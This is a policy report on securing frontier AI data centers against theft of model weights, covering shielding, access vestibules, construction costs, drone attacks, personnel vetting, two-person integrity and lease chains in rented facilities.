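A shielded room works only if the builder treats every opening. A training presentation from the Society of American Military Engineers lists the usual parts, including shielded doors, filters on power lines, non-conducting sections in metal pipes, and waveguides, which are metal tubes that let air through but block most radio waves. A large hall has far more pipes and cables than a secure office, so it needs many more of these parts, and a fault in any of them can let signals out.

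The draft also calls for shielded enclosures around the racks that process protected models, built to a separate specification, NSA 94-106. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* (In Compliance Magazine, 2022) reports growing confusion in the industry over the two sets of shielding requirements. A contract should therefore specify which standard applies to the room and which to the racks. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how much shielding the racks need.

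Distance can reduce the need for shielding. The manual calls for shielding when signals are too strong at the edge of the area that the site can inspect for listening equipment. In open air, a signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so a listener kept ten times as far away receives a hundredth of the power. Extra land helps less against signals that travel along pipes and cables.

Shielding an entire hall is probably a poor investment for a site that does not aim for SL5. Encryption keys are a more realistic target than whole weights, so an owner could shield only the small room that holds the keys.

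### Doors and alarms

Every entrance to and exit from a Red Zone needs an access control vestibule, or mantrap, which is a small space between two doors that cannot both be open at once. People have to prove their identity in more than one way, and sensors detect whether anyone has followed them in. The vestibule stops an intruder from slipping in behind an employee and makes it harder to use a borrowed badge.

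Staff and equipment pass through these doors often in an AI hall. Lee and colleagues report that, after recent improvements, Meta's training runs go more than 54,000 GPU-hours between interruptions. At that rate, a run on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every half hour. Software can fix many of these interruptions, but a large hall still needs frequent repairs and deliveries. At least one entrance therefore has to be big enough for a full rack. Otherwise, staff will be tempted to hold both doors open or bring equipment in through an emergency exit.

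The draft also requires motion sensors and alarms at every entry point. Its deadline for responding to an alarm depends on how the site stores protected information:

- Five minutes for open storage, where the information is accessible outside approved safes.
- Fifteen minutes for closed storage, where staff lock everything in approved safes before they leave.

A running cluster can't be locked in a safe, so an AI hall counts as open storage and has a five-minute limit. However, the manual allows 15 minutes for open storage at sites with layered security. The draft's short summary omits this exception, and a later version should say whether it applies.

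The difference between the two response-time limits could matter in a theft. Guards who arrive within either limit could interrupt a half-hour copy to a portable drive, but an intruder can pull drives out of a server much faster. To prevent the intruder from taking the drives, the fence and outer doors have to delay them until the guards arrive.

### What a builder can add later

IAPS notes that including security features from the start is sometimes necessary, not just cheaper. The work involved determines which features these are. The ratings below are judgments, since comparable cost figures for AI halls do not seem to exist.

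| Measure | Difficulty of adding it to a finished site |
|---|---|
| Cameras, alarms, badge readers, guards | Fairly easy while the site is running |
| Outer fence and gates | Easy if the owner has enough land |
| Mantraps | Moderate if the entrances have spare floor space, otherwise hard |
| Separate Red and Black Zones | Hard if halls share cables, power or cooling |
| Continuous walls and ceiling | Hard, because crews have to work around running machines or empty the hall |
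| Shielding and filters for a whole hall | Very hard, because every pipe, cable and door needs treatment |
| Distance from roads and neighbors | Impossible without buying more land |

Builders who do this work give similar advice. Bryan Construction's *How to Build a SCIF* says an existing building can be renovated but describes gutting it to the studs, which is expensive in an office and far more expensive in a hall full of running accelerators. DAVIS Construction's *ICD 705 RF Shielding Requirements* (2025) says the trades responsible for cooling, power, computers, security and outer walls have to coordinate early so that openings and shielding align. Both companies sell this work, but the government's manual is even stricter. It calls for the official who will approve the room to see the security plans before anyone designs the building, orders materials or signs contracts.

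*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a presentation by Comer and Young (2026), describes a method for designing a site that could resist a state attacker. They conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose data center "has limited upside". They prefer a custom design with restrictions similar to those of the inference site proposed by RAND, where Comer works. The slides don't include a test of this design against a conventional one.

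A developer that can't afford a full Red Zone can still keep the option of building one later. The cheapest preparations are extra land, liquid cooling, spare floor space at the entrances, and separate power and cooling for at least one hall. Tents can also be part of a secure plan if the developer uses them for less sensitive models while it builds a hardened hall. That plan will be hard to follow because the developer will be under pressure to use every available accelerator for its newest model.

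### What secure construction costs

No published figures appear to exist for the cost or construction time of ICD 705 space at the scale of an AI data center. The available figures are for offices and similar rooms. Plante Moran, an advisory firm, estimates in *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) that larger SCIFs cost about $500 per square foot and that small or complex ones often cost more than $1,000. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives a range of $350 to $1,000.

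At $500 to $1,000 per square foot, a 125,000-square-foot hall would cost $62.5 million to $125 million, and six would cost $375 million to $750 million. The true figure could be lower, because the cost per square foot usually falls as rooms get larger, or higher, because ordinary SCIFs don't have tens of megawatts of power and cooling passing through their walls. Construction security also adds to the cost. SAME's *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire* explains that builders have to keep in secure storage everything they will install, "from bags of screws to entire air handlers".

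These sums are large but probably affordable given what the accelerators cost. The chips in Meta's six Ohio tents are probably worth billions of dollars, according to Сизов (2026), *Meta краде тактику у Tesla та будує центри обробки даних у наметах*, a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's reporting.

Time is the harder problem because government accreditation usually takes six to 18 months on top of planning and construction, according to Plante Moran, and the whole process can take several years. If accreditation held up an entire $50 billion site for six months, the delay would cost about $5 billion by the earlier calculation, several times the estimate for the six secure halls. The draft avoids the wait for a government official by letting the company's own security chief or site security manager certify the building, but it expresses uncertainty about how much assurance this provides.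 The company would still need time to test the shielding and repair any faults. It could reduce the cost of delay by opening its ordinary halls first and keeping protected models out of them until the secure hall is ready.

### Neighbors, police and public records

The draft doesn't set a minimum distance from public roads or other buildings. With more distance, guards can notice strangers sooner, stray signals have more room to fade, and a vehicle has farther to travel before it reaches a wall. The government's manual calls it critical to identify the other occupants of the same and adjacent buildings. It also says a site may need more protection in areas where countries with advanced spying technology have a diplomatic presence. Neighbors can change, so the owner may want to buy the surrounding land or restrict its use.

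A remote site may be far from the police. An officer driving at 60 miles per hour covers only five miles in five minutes, not counting the time to answer the call and get through the gates. A rural county may have only a few deputies on duty at night. A site there can meet a five-minute response limit only with its own guards, and would use the police as reinforcements. An assessor should ask for the results of timed drills, held both day and night, and not rely on a letter of support from the sheriff.

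Nobody can keep a gigawatt site secret. Сизов describes how Thomas followed the construction of Meta's tents through city permits and satellite photographs, and Meta has written publicly about the project. A defender should assume that a foreign service knows where the site is, how large it is and roughly when each building opened.

The interior is easier to keep private. Detailed drawings can show where the cables run, how thick the walls are and which rooms have extra protection. Under the government's manual, builders of a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) follow a written security plan when handling its drawings. A commercial developer usually has to submit drawings to a local building department. Public-records laws differ between states, so the developer should find out what the public will be able to see before filing anything.

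### Attack from the air

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the Gulf. According to the company's account, quoted in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026), drones hit two sites in the UAE directly, and another landed close to a site in Bahrain. The attacks damaged buildings and cut power, and the water used to fight fires caused further damage.

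The effects lasted much longer than the attack. In September, AWS said it could not recover data stored only in its Bahrain region or only in one of the three zones of its UAE region. Cloud companies divide a region into zones so that customers can survive the loss of one, but the damage in Bahrain affected several zones, more than the design could handle. The war also continued to threaten the sites. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that Iran claimed in July to have hit the hub with cruise missiles, but the claim came from state-linked media.

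A lab that lost a site this way would probably still have copies of its weights elsewhere. It would lose computing capacity, perhaps for a year or more, and any training progress since the last checkpoint stored at another site. AWS's customers found that copies in the same region may not be enough.

An attack could also make theft easier. Fire crews need to enter quickly, walls and doors may be broken, and damaged drives may still hold readable data. A site's emergency plan should specify who guards the debris and who destroys the drives.

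Walls that satisfy ICD 705 offer little protection against explosives. Brookings lists reinforced construction, underground halls, drone jamming and air defenses as possible measures, but warns that they are expensive and may fail against a sustained swarm of cheap drones or an attack on the power supply. *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the UAE is considering underground data centers.

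At a site in the American interior, theft seems much more likely than a military strike, so the owner would probably do better to spend on guards and access control than on a bombproof roof. Protecting transformers and cooling equipment against saboteurs on the ground is still worthwhile.

### Building at home or abroad

Companies have good commercial reasons to build overseas. Some countries offer plentiful energy, quick permits and large subsidies, and Gulf states also have money to invest in AI companies. Inference sites benefit from being near foreign users. The case for moving training abroad is weaker, because the US is already among the fastest countries at connecting data centers to power, according to Brookings.

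The security risks depend on the country. A host government may have legal powers to demand data or change how a site operates. A company that has spent billions on a site cannot easily leave during a dispute, which gives the host influence over the company. No agreement with the host can guarantee that a third country will not attack the site.

US rules for protecting government secrets are stricter abroad. Layered security is mandatory for every SCIF (a facility for handling classified intelligence) outside the country and optional inside it. In the most threatened locations, the rules say to avoid open storage and allow it only case by case, with the information in a vault, cleared Americans present around the clock, and guards who respond to alarms within five minutes. Since a running AI hall is open storage, following these rules would mean building a vault around the entire hall. The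 rules don't apply to commercial weights, and the government keeps its threat ratings for individual cities secret. But the rules suggest how cautious the government would be with an asset it considered equally sensitive.

The Emirati complex shows how these risks can affect a project. Officials said that OpenAI would be its first tenant and eventually take 20% of its 5 gigawatts. Six months after the drone strikes, OpenAI had not signed a lease, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). The report says the deal appears to have stalled, but OpenAI has not explained why, so the strikes may not be the only reason.

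Brookings argues that the useful question is which work to allow in which countries, since companies already run many AI data centers abroad. For now, it is probably best to keep training and unreleased models in the US, or in close allies with strong security services, and to use other countries for released models, which are the ones foreign customers use. A lab that sends weights abroad should keep the encryption keys at home and release them only when a machine starts up. If the site comes under attack or the host government seizes it, the lab can withhold the keys, and anyone who cuts the power to move the machines will find only encrypted files on the drives.

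## Builders, technicians and guards

Thousands of people may help build a large AI data center, and a few hundred may run it afterwards. Most of the builders leave before any weights arrive. The technicians, cleaners and guards who follow them may work within reach of the machines for years, so the site's operator has to decide whom to trust there and who else must be present while they work.

### How many people build and run a site

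Some of the most detailed public workforce figures come from Abilene, Texas, the flagship site of Stargate, a $500 billion AI infrastructure project that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced in January 2025. The developer, Crusoe, had over 1,000 construction workers there at the time, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). The number was later roughly 6,000, according to Construction Owners. *Broken Bones, Lawsuits, and NDAs* (Chow, 2026) reports Oracle's total for the first Abilene campus as some 8,000 people and 20 million hours of work. That averages 2,500 hours each, or about 42 weeks at 60 hours a week, a schedule that a union electrician told Chow is now common on data center jobs. Construction began in 2024, so the average worker probably stayed for half of the project or less.

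The permanent workforce is far smaller. Microsoft's numbers for Texas, which Advisor Perspectives and Gizmodo report, show a similar drop.

| Project | Construction workers | Operating staff |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate, first Abilene campus | Over 1,000 in January 2025, later about 6,000 | 57 guaranteed, about 300 expected |
| Microsoft data centers in Texas | 2,892 jobs at the peak of building new sites | 325 employees in early 2025; 791 employees and contractors expected by the end of 2026 |

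The guarantee of 57 is only a minimum, of the kind that subsidy deals often include.

Employers are struggling to fill both kinds of job. The staffing company Kelly Services describes an acute shortage of skilled data center workers. Data center positions are expected to total 650,000 by 2026, 30% more than in 2023 (Kalser, *Data center employers face acute shortage of skilled workers, report finds*, 2026). A contractors' association survey found a hiring crunch in data center construction even as the rest of the building market cooled (Seattle DJC, *Data center demands are adding pressure to a tight construction labor market*, 2026). In Georgia, data centers are drawing skilled workers away from other projects (Hansen, *Data center build-out creates new stress test for Georgia construction firms*, 2026). Wages in the skilled trades are rising (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, *AI data center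 boom fueling a construction worker crunch*, 2026), and contractors are adding benefits to attract crews.

This shortage makes vetting harder. An electrician with three job offers may turn down the one that requires a long questionnaire and a two-month wait. A manager who is ten people short has a reason to let someone start before the checks are complete.

### Construction crews

Large projects have many layers of employers. According to Construction Digest, three prime contractors divided the Crusoe work in West Texas and started in Abilene just five months after forming a team. Each prime contractor hires subcontractors, who may hire others. In an article about injuries, Chow reports that responsibility for workers' safety becomes diffuse along this chain, though Oracle says the site is far safer than most. Responsibility for checking identities can become diffuse in the same way on any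 large project. The owner may know which company is installing the cable trays without knowing who its workers are.

Builders work on a site before the weights arrive, but they could still leave a hidden device in a wall or a gap above a ceiling, for example, or take a copy of the drawings. The government's manual for intelligence facilities therefore also restricts who may build them. Inside the US, its preference is for American companies that use US citizens. It allows permanent residents if the approving official takes steps to reduce the risk, but requires citizens for installing and testing the alarms.

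Vetting 6,000 people to that standard is impractical, and most of them never need to touch a sensitive room. A developer can limit access by stage instead:

1. Ordinary crews put up the structure, with identity checks and a daily log.
2. A smaller, vetted crew builds the inner walls, alarms and shielding. Inspectors photograph the inside of each wall before the crew closes it.
3. Everyone leaves. The owner searches the rooms, changes the locks and cancels every construction badge.
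4. Vetted installers bring in the servers, which hold no weights yet.
5. The lab loads the weights, and the permanent access rules begin.

This sequence works well for a single building, but campuses usually open one hall at a time. DatacenterDynamics reported plans for 10 to 20 data centers at Abilene, and Oracle was hiring people to operate the site while construction continued. On such a campus, a finished hall may operate for years next to a construction site with thousands of workers. It needs its own fence, gate and parking, and construction badges must not open any of its doors.

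### Technicians, vendors, cleaners and guards

Oracle's early job advertisements for the large Abilene site included at least 35 openings for technicians, three for site leads and one for a physical security manager. Technicians replace failed parts, so they have the best excuse to open a server and carry something away from it. Installers arrive in large groups whenever the owner replaces a generation of accelerators. Outside companies service the pumps, batteries and fire systems, and cleaners go almost everywhere.

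RAND would exclude most of these outsiders at SL4 by never allowing third parties into the protected area. Thiergart and colleagues would let vendors in under escort, even at SL5. Escorting is more practical for a site with complicated cooling equipment, but it works only if the escort understands the vendor's work. An untrained escort can check that a technician takes nothing out, but may not notice if the technician plugs in the wrong device.

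The industry has started to take these risks more seriously. *The New Front Line* (Kleyman, 2026) describes a survey by AFCOM, an association of data center managers. Human threats, from inside or outside, were among the top concerns for 61% of respondents and ransomware for 58%, the first time in ten years that human threats ranked first. In the previous one to two years, 84% had changed their physical security requirements, often by vetting vendors and contractors more strictly, though this doesn't prove that their practices changed. Kleyman recommends comparing door records with computer logins. Staff should investigate if a technician's account is active in one hall while their badge is in another.

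Colleagues are another source of warnings. RAND cites a Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data out, people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest. Confidentiality agreements are common on these projects, according to Chow, and a worker could easily misread one as a ban on reporting a colleague. Contracts should say plainly that workers may report suspicions to the lab's security team and to the authorities. Subcontractors' employees also need a way to report without going through their own boss.

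Guards are also a problem because contract guarding is often low-paid work with high turnover. Covering one guard post around the clock takes 168 hours a week. If each guard works about 35 hours a week after leave, sickness and training, each post needs 4.8 guards, and four posts need about 20. These guards also have to answer alarms, but under the SL5 draft standard, a guard without top-level vetting can't enter a Red Zone unescorted, and the draft contains no exception for emergencies. A site should either vet its response guards to the top level or write an emergency rule that requires searching everyone who went in.

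### The five sensitivity levels

Thiergart and colleagues assign every job one of five sensitivity levels (SenL-1 to SenL-5), based on its access to protected models and critical infrastructure. SenL-1 covers jobs with ordinary access to company systems, and SenL-5 covers custodians of the weights. These levels are separate from RAND's SL1 to SL5, which apply to systems rather than people.

| Level | Checks and monitoring | What the person agrees to |
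|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Background form; periodic criminal checks and account audits | A standard confidentiality agreement; monitoring |
| SenL-3 | The same form, with closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the person and with references | Giving notice of travel; needing a second person's approval for critical actions |
| SenL-5 | The same interviews, with intensive monitoring of work on protected systems | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving the job |

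Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the US government's long form for security clearances. The company checks the answers against sources it may lawfully use, and repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. Even at SL3, two levels lower, RAND calls for extensive screening every six months for people with access to weights or sensitive systems. The draft relies more on monitoring between screenings than RAND does.

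Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and even they may not be there alone. Two-person integrity requires two authorized people to be present at all times. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and vendors, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and the site logs everything they do. The draft has a similar rule for computer commands, called dual authorization. Two people must approve a critical operation on the weights, and at least one must be a SenL-5 custodian. A site needs both rules because someone could steal a drive without entering a command.

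### How many cleared people a site needs

Two-person integrity at SenL-5 requires about ten people per Red Zone, not counting visitor escorts. Filling two posts around the clock takes 2 × 168 = 336 hours a week, or 9.6 people working 35 hours each.

Suppose a site has 100,000 accelerators across six halls, each a separate Red Zone. At the interruption rate Meta reports for its training runs, the site would have about 310 interruptions a week. Suppose a quarter of them, or about 80 a week, need a repair by hand, and each repair takes an escort two hours. Suppose also that 40 outside installers, each working 50 hours a week, are replacing one generation of hardware with the next. The draft doesn't specify how many visitors one escort may watch, so the example assumes a limit of four.

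| Task | Cleared hours per week | People |
|---|---|---|
| Two posts in each of six halls | 2,016 | 57.6 |
| Escorts for 80 repairs | 160 | 4.6 |
| Ten escorts for 40 installers | 500 | 14.3 |
| Total | 2,676 | 76.5 |

The site would need about 77 people with the highest level of vetting, roughly a quarter of the permanent workforce expected at Abilene. If every installer needed a personal escort, the total would rise to about 120. If a fifth of the 77 left each year and one in four candidates failed the vetting, the company would have to screen about 20 people a year to keep those positions filled.

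A large roster conflicts with the security goal of keeping the number of trusted people small, in the low tens according to some of RAND's experts. People with physical access to a server can't necessarily read what is on it, especially if the weights are encrypted, but a foreign intelligence service could recruit any of them.

A made-up example shows why staff should work in pairs. Suppose each cleared person has a 1% chance of secretly working for a foreign service. Among 77 people, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁷⁷, or about 54%. The chance that both members of a particular pair do is only 1 in 10,000. This assumes that the recruits are independent, which may be wrong because a spy could recruit a friend. There is also about an 18% chance that the roster contains at least two spies, who would try to share a shift. Managers should therefore choose the pairs and change them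 without much notice.

The staffing total depends greatly on what "at all times" means. The calculation assumes that two people are in every hall day and night. The rule could also mean that nobody may be inside without a second authorized person, so a hall could stand empty with its alarms on. Cleared technicians could then make the 80 repairs themselves in pairs, which would take 320 hours a week, or about ten people for all six halls. Two vetted response guards on every shift would add about ten more. In an ordinary week without installers, this second reading requires about 20 people instead of 62 and leaves fewer people near the machines, but it relies more on the alarms. The next version of the standard should make clear which meaning applies.

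### What a private employer may check

A private company in the US can confirm an applicant's identity, past jobs and qualifications, call references and usually test for drugs. With the applicant's written permission, it can also buy a report on their criminal record and, in many states, their credit history. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the company must give the applicant a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it, so they have a chance to correct errors.

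Other laws limit what it may do:

- The Employee Polygraph Protection Act bars most private employers from using lie detectors in hiring, with narrow exceptions that include some guard companies.
- Civil rights law can make a blanket ban on people with criminal records illegal if it excludes some racial groups more than others and the job doesn't justify it.
- Immigration law generally forbids a company to favor citizens over refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents, unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it.

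A contractor building an intelligence facility to the government's construction manual is allowed to hire only citizens for the alarm work because its government contract requires it. A developer who follows the manual voluntarily has no such contract and could break the law by using the same hiring rule.

State laws differ as well. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects fingerprints or face scans, so a site there needs a signed form from every contractor who uses a fingerprint reader. People can sue if the company doesn't ask. Thiergart and colleagues list Illinois and California as states where it is uncertain how much monitoring is feasible. A developer comparing states should ask an employment lawyer about these rules before choosing a site.

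A company that runs every background check the law allows may still miss a trained agent. These checks are good at finding people who have been in trouble, but an intelligence service would choose a candidate with a clean record or fabricate the record, and a private company can't search classified government files for signs of the deception. The draft calls its vetting levels the strongest feasible private imitation of government clearances, but does not settle whether they are good enough for SL5.

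### What government vetting would add

The US government bases how thoroughly it vets someone on how much damage they could do in their position, according to its *PV Basics Fact Sheet*. The draft's five levels follow the same logic. The government has an advantage because its investigators can consult law enforcement and intelligence records, and because a deliberate lie on its form is a federal crime. Vetting also continues after the first approval. PolicyRisk's summary of the law behind these later reviews lists commercial, social media and watchlist data among their sources.

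A lab can't simply ask for clearances. The government normally sponsors one only for a person who needs classified information, and it rarely clears anyone who isn't a citizen. Most people who replace drives in a commercial data center need no classified information. The government also decides whether people are fit for a job or eligible for a "position of public trust", which RAND distinguishes from clearances in a separate study of federal vetting. Similar vetting for AI technicians might suit the work better than a clearance, though it would probably need new legislation.

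The SL5 Task Force seems to be moving in this direction. Its *Personnel Screening*, an unofficial copy of what appears to be a later version of the draft, describes two paths to the highest levels of vetting. One is a formal partnership with the government, which gives the strongest assurance but may require new legal authority. The other is the private system of sensitivity levels, which a lab can start on its own.

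The nuclear power industry already uses an intermediate form of screening. Nevo proposes that federal agencies design screening for AI staff with sensitive access, and cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent for the changes in employment law that this might require. Private companies own most American nuclear plants and decide who may enter the protected areas unescorted. Federal rules require them to verify each person's identity, work history, credit and reputation, arrange a psychological assessment, and send fingerprints to the FBI for a criminal history check. Staff must also take random drug and alcohol tests and report worrying behavior by colleagues. Anyone refused access can ask for a review.

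This model has two features that AI sites lack. A federal law gives the companies access to FBI records, and the rules are mandatory, so no plant can gain an advantage by skipping them. The model covers contractors as well as employees and does not depend on classified work, though it would not give an AI company everything that a clearance investigation offers. Congress could probably adapt it faster than create a new clearance system.

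Government vetting also fails sometimes. RAND's examples of human spying include Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba from inside the Defense Intelligence Agency, and Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow. Both were American citizens with clearances who went undetected for well over a decade. A site where everyone held a clearance would therefore still need two-person integrity.

### Delay, cost and fairness

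The main drawback of vetting is the time it takes. A thorough investigation can easily take longer than putting up one of Meta's tents, so a company that starts vetting when construction starts may finish a hall before anyone is allowed to run it. To avoid this, the company can start vetting earlier, transfer vetted staff from other sites, or let new people work under escort while they wait. The draft permits provisional access with extra safeguards. A hurried operator will be tempted to make that access permanent, so an assessor should ask how many people have it and for how long.

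Salaries and benefits for 77 people, at an assumed $150,000 each, cost about $12 million a year, less than 2% of the earlier estimate for a month's delay at a $50 billion site. The owner can easily afford to pay cleared technicians well above the market rate, which would also reduce turnover.

The objections about civil liberties are harder to answer. A chapter in Open Casebook says that the clearance system gives little weight to the individual's interests and allows only limited appeals. Private vetting could be worse if a company gives no reasons and other labs quietly follow its decision. It also creates a file on each employee's debts, relationships and foreign contacts. In a breach disclosed in 2015, hackers took records on 21.5 million people, mostly from background investigations, from the US government's personnel office. A lab's smaller collection would be just as useful to a foreign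 recruiter. The lab should keep these files out of its ordinary personnel system, delete them on a schedule, and offer an appeal to someone outside the security team. It should also limit the deepest checks to roles that need them. Under the draft, an accountant at SenL-1 would fill in the same long disclosure form as a weight custodian, though the case for it is strong only for the custodian and weak for the accountant.

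Discrimination by nationality is a particular danger. Foreign intelligence services pressure people through relatives at home, so questions about foreign ties are reasonable. But a rule that excludes everyone born in a certain country would probably be illegal, would deprive labs of many of their best researchers, and would not have stopped Montes or Hanssen. *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024), from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, forbids unlawful discrimination by government vetting staff. A private program should likewise judge individual circumstances. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet worked out equivalent checks for people who aren't US citizens or who work in foreign offices.

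A small town may not have enough suitable people. Abilene has about 130,000 residents, but some regions that compete for data centers have far fewer. A site that needs 77 cleared people, about 20 guards and regular replacements would have to recruit many of them from elsewhere. Kelly Services suggests recruiting from telecommunications and the power grid, and former military and nuclear plant staff are another source. Local hiring can also weaken the two-person rule, because two people on the same shift may be relatives or old friends. A region that wants such a site could help by paying for technician training, and vetting could begin during the course.

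### Needing fewer people near the weights

The most effective way to answer these objections is to reduce the number of people who need top-level vetting. Much of this depends on the layout. If the pumps, filters and electrical panels are in a corridor outside the Red Zone, the companies that service them never need to enter it. Offices, storerooms and repair benches for equipment that has never held protected data can also be outside the zone. Cleared technicians can do the little cleaning that a sealed hall requires.

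The operator can also send people in less often. Software can diagnose a fault remotely and move the work to another machine, so the repair can wait. If a pair of technicians visits each hall once a week to make all repairs, a failed server waits three and a half days on average. With 80 failures a week and eight accelerators per server, about 320 of the 100,000 accelerators would be idle at any time, or 0.3%. The loss would be larger in newer designs where one fault can stop a whole rack, but it is still small compared with the benefit of keeping people out on most days.

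Robots may eventually swap some parts, which would reduce the number of staff visits. But the robots would need maintenance themselves, and an attacker who controlled one could physically tamper with equipment inside the Red Zone. For the next few years, batching repairs and keeping support equipment outside the zone are more dependable ways to reduce staffing.

Installing a new generation of hardware is the hardest job to limit to a few people, because it brings in dozens of outsiders at once. The best solution is to take the weights out of the hall first. The lab erases or removes every drive that held them, shuts down the machines and opens the hall to the installers as if it were a construction site. When they finish, the owner searches the hall, cancels their badges and tests the alarms before the weights return. The hall earns nothing during this work, so the owner should include the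 downtime in its upgrade schedule from the start.

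## Shared buildings and rented capacity

A lab can decide who goes near its weights only if it controls the building, or if the company in control has agreed to the lab's rules. Labs rent much of their capacity. Anthropic alone has signed $530 billion of data center leasing deals and is pressing its partners to finish the sites sooner, according to Vaughan's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint*.

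### Forms of occupancy

A lab that owns its building chooses its own guards, contractors and visitor rules. Google and Meta own many of their sites, but smaller labs rarely have the money or staff to build at this scale.

Leasing a whole building can give a lab almost as much control, depending on who runs it. The law firm Morgan Lewis describes some leases in which the landlord provides full service and others in which the tenant handles nearly all maintenance and operation. Tenants who want to keep the landlord out once the shell is finished often prefer to run the building themselves. They need experience or an operator they trust, and they take on the liability.

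Often a cloud company rents the building from the landlord, installs servers and sells the use of them to the lab. The lab may have no contract with the landlord. In that case, its security rules apply to the building's guards only if the cloud company has put them in its own lease.

Several tenants can also share a building through colocation, with each renting space, power and cooling from the company that owns or runs it. A license proposed for Los Angeles County covers one 870-kilowatt hall in a building from 2010. The operator provides the access control, power and cooling, and county staff come in daily to look after the servers. A hall for frontier AI may use 30 times as much power, but a lab could rent one on similar terms. However, other tenants' technicians and visitors have good reasons to be near the lab's hall, so guards are less likely to notice an intruder.

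RAND rules out shared machines from SL3 and wants a separate room from SL4, but neither rule requires a separate building.

### Who controls the doors in four real chains

A lease in Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2025) shows how many parties can be involved in a single building. One Applied Digital company owns the land and leases it to another, which leases a building with six 25-megawatt halls to CoreWeave, an AI cloud company. A bank holds a mortgage on the property. CoreWeave may let its own customers install equipment in the halls without asking the landlord, as long as they follow the lease and the building's rules.

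Applied Digital provides the guards, keycards and cameras. It also maintains the power, liquid cooling and fire systems, while CoreWeave looks after the inside of the halls. The public filing omits the schedule of detailed security requirements, so outsiders can't judge how strict they are. A lab that rents from CoreWeave in such a building would depend on guards hired by a company it may have no contract with.

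TeraWulf's *Form of Recognition Agreement* (2025) shows a longer chain of parties in New York, running from a landowner through two companies on TeraWulf's side to Fluidstack. TeraWulf is a bitcoin miner that now also hosts AI, and Fluidstack is an AI cloud company with its own customers. Google guarantees $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's lease obligations for more than 360 megawatts, according to Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025). Google also received warrants for about 14% of TeraWulf, according to Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf to Expand AI Hosting Agreements With Fluidstack*.

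In return for the guarantee, Google has a say in who occupies the building. Google can take over the lease if Fluidstack becomes insolvent or stops paying rent, and during the first six years it generally must do so once equipment for half of the agreed power is in place. Fluidstack's largest customers would then have up to 12 months to use the space or move out. They would have to follow Google's security policies, and Google's staff could be present whenever the customers' staff were inside.

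The agreement doesn't name these customers. *Anthropic's S-1*, an analysis on the investor website Augment, relays reports that chips leased to Anthropic will go to sites in New York, Texas and other states. This is weak evidence that Anthropic is one of the customers. If it is, a default by Fluidstack could put a competing lab in charge of the space around Anthropic's machines.

A similar agreement in Texas first gives the landlord and Google 90 days to agree on a new tenant, according to Law Insider's *Recognition Agreement* (2025), a copy of a contract between Fluidstack, Google and a subsidiary of Cipher, another bitcoin miner. At another Texas site, Fluidstack was a subtenant on land owned by the data center company Aligned, according to TeraWulf's *Form 10-K*. Fluidstack's landlord there was a venture 50.1% owned by TeraWulf, which sold its stake to a group led by Fluidstack in July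 2026, according to TMTPost's *TeraWulf与Anthropic签署20年AI数据中心租约，合同收入约190亿美元*.

Anthropic has also started to lease directly. It signed a 20-year lease with TeraWulf in Kentucky, worth about $19 billion (Skibell 2026, *Bitcoin miner bets on AI with $19B deal in Kentucky*). The site will have 401 megawatts and should open in stages from late 2027. Without a cloud company in between, the lab can negotiate over doors and guards with the building's owner before the building is finished.

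Anthropic has much less control under its deal with SpaceX. Cape Fear Advisors reports in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two SpaceX clusters, and that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. SpaceX also owns xAI, a rival lab.

| Chain | Doors, guards and cameras | Power and cooling | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Digital, CoreWeave, its customers | Applied Digital | Applied Digital | CoreWeave or its customers |
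| TeraWulf, Fluidstack, its customers | Probably TeraWulf, since the Fluidstack lease uses many of the same terms as CoreWeave's | Probably TeraWulf | Fluidstack, its customers or Google |
| TeraWulf, Anthropic | Depends on the lease | Depends on the lease | Anthropic or its suppliers |
| SpaceX, Anthropic | Presumably SpaceX | Presumably SpaceX | SpaceX |

Labs often rent computing capacity from competitors. Amazon hosts Anthropic's models and sells rival ones, and an analyst told Fortune (2026) that Amazon will often see Anthropic as "the enemy". Deliberate theft by the host is unlikely, because a large cloud company would lose far more from a theft scandal than it could gain from a copy. The greater danger is that a foreign intelligence service recruits one of the host's employees, whom the lab never vetted.

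The chips may have yet another owner. Cape Fear Advisors describes a company that bought Google-designed chips, leases them to Anthropic, and carries about $35 billion of debt. If a lab stopped paying its lease, the owner or its lenders might want the hardware back. The lab should secure the right to erase or destroy every drive before anyone removes the machines.

### Putting a Weight Enclave in a rented building

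The SL5 draft standard doesn't require a lab to own its building. Colocation companies took part in the work behind it, and its acknowledgments include Fluidstack's security chief. But the standard's network rules are very different from normal practice in rented data centers. Thiergart and colleagues confine each Weight Enclave to one facility, cap its outgoing data, and require larger transfers to be made on encrypted drives. They also forbid any connection between the wider SL5 network around the enclaves and outside networks.

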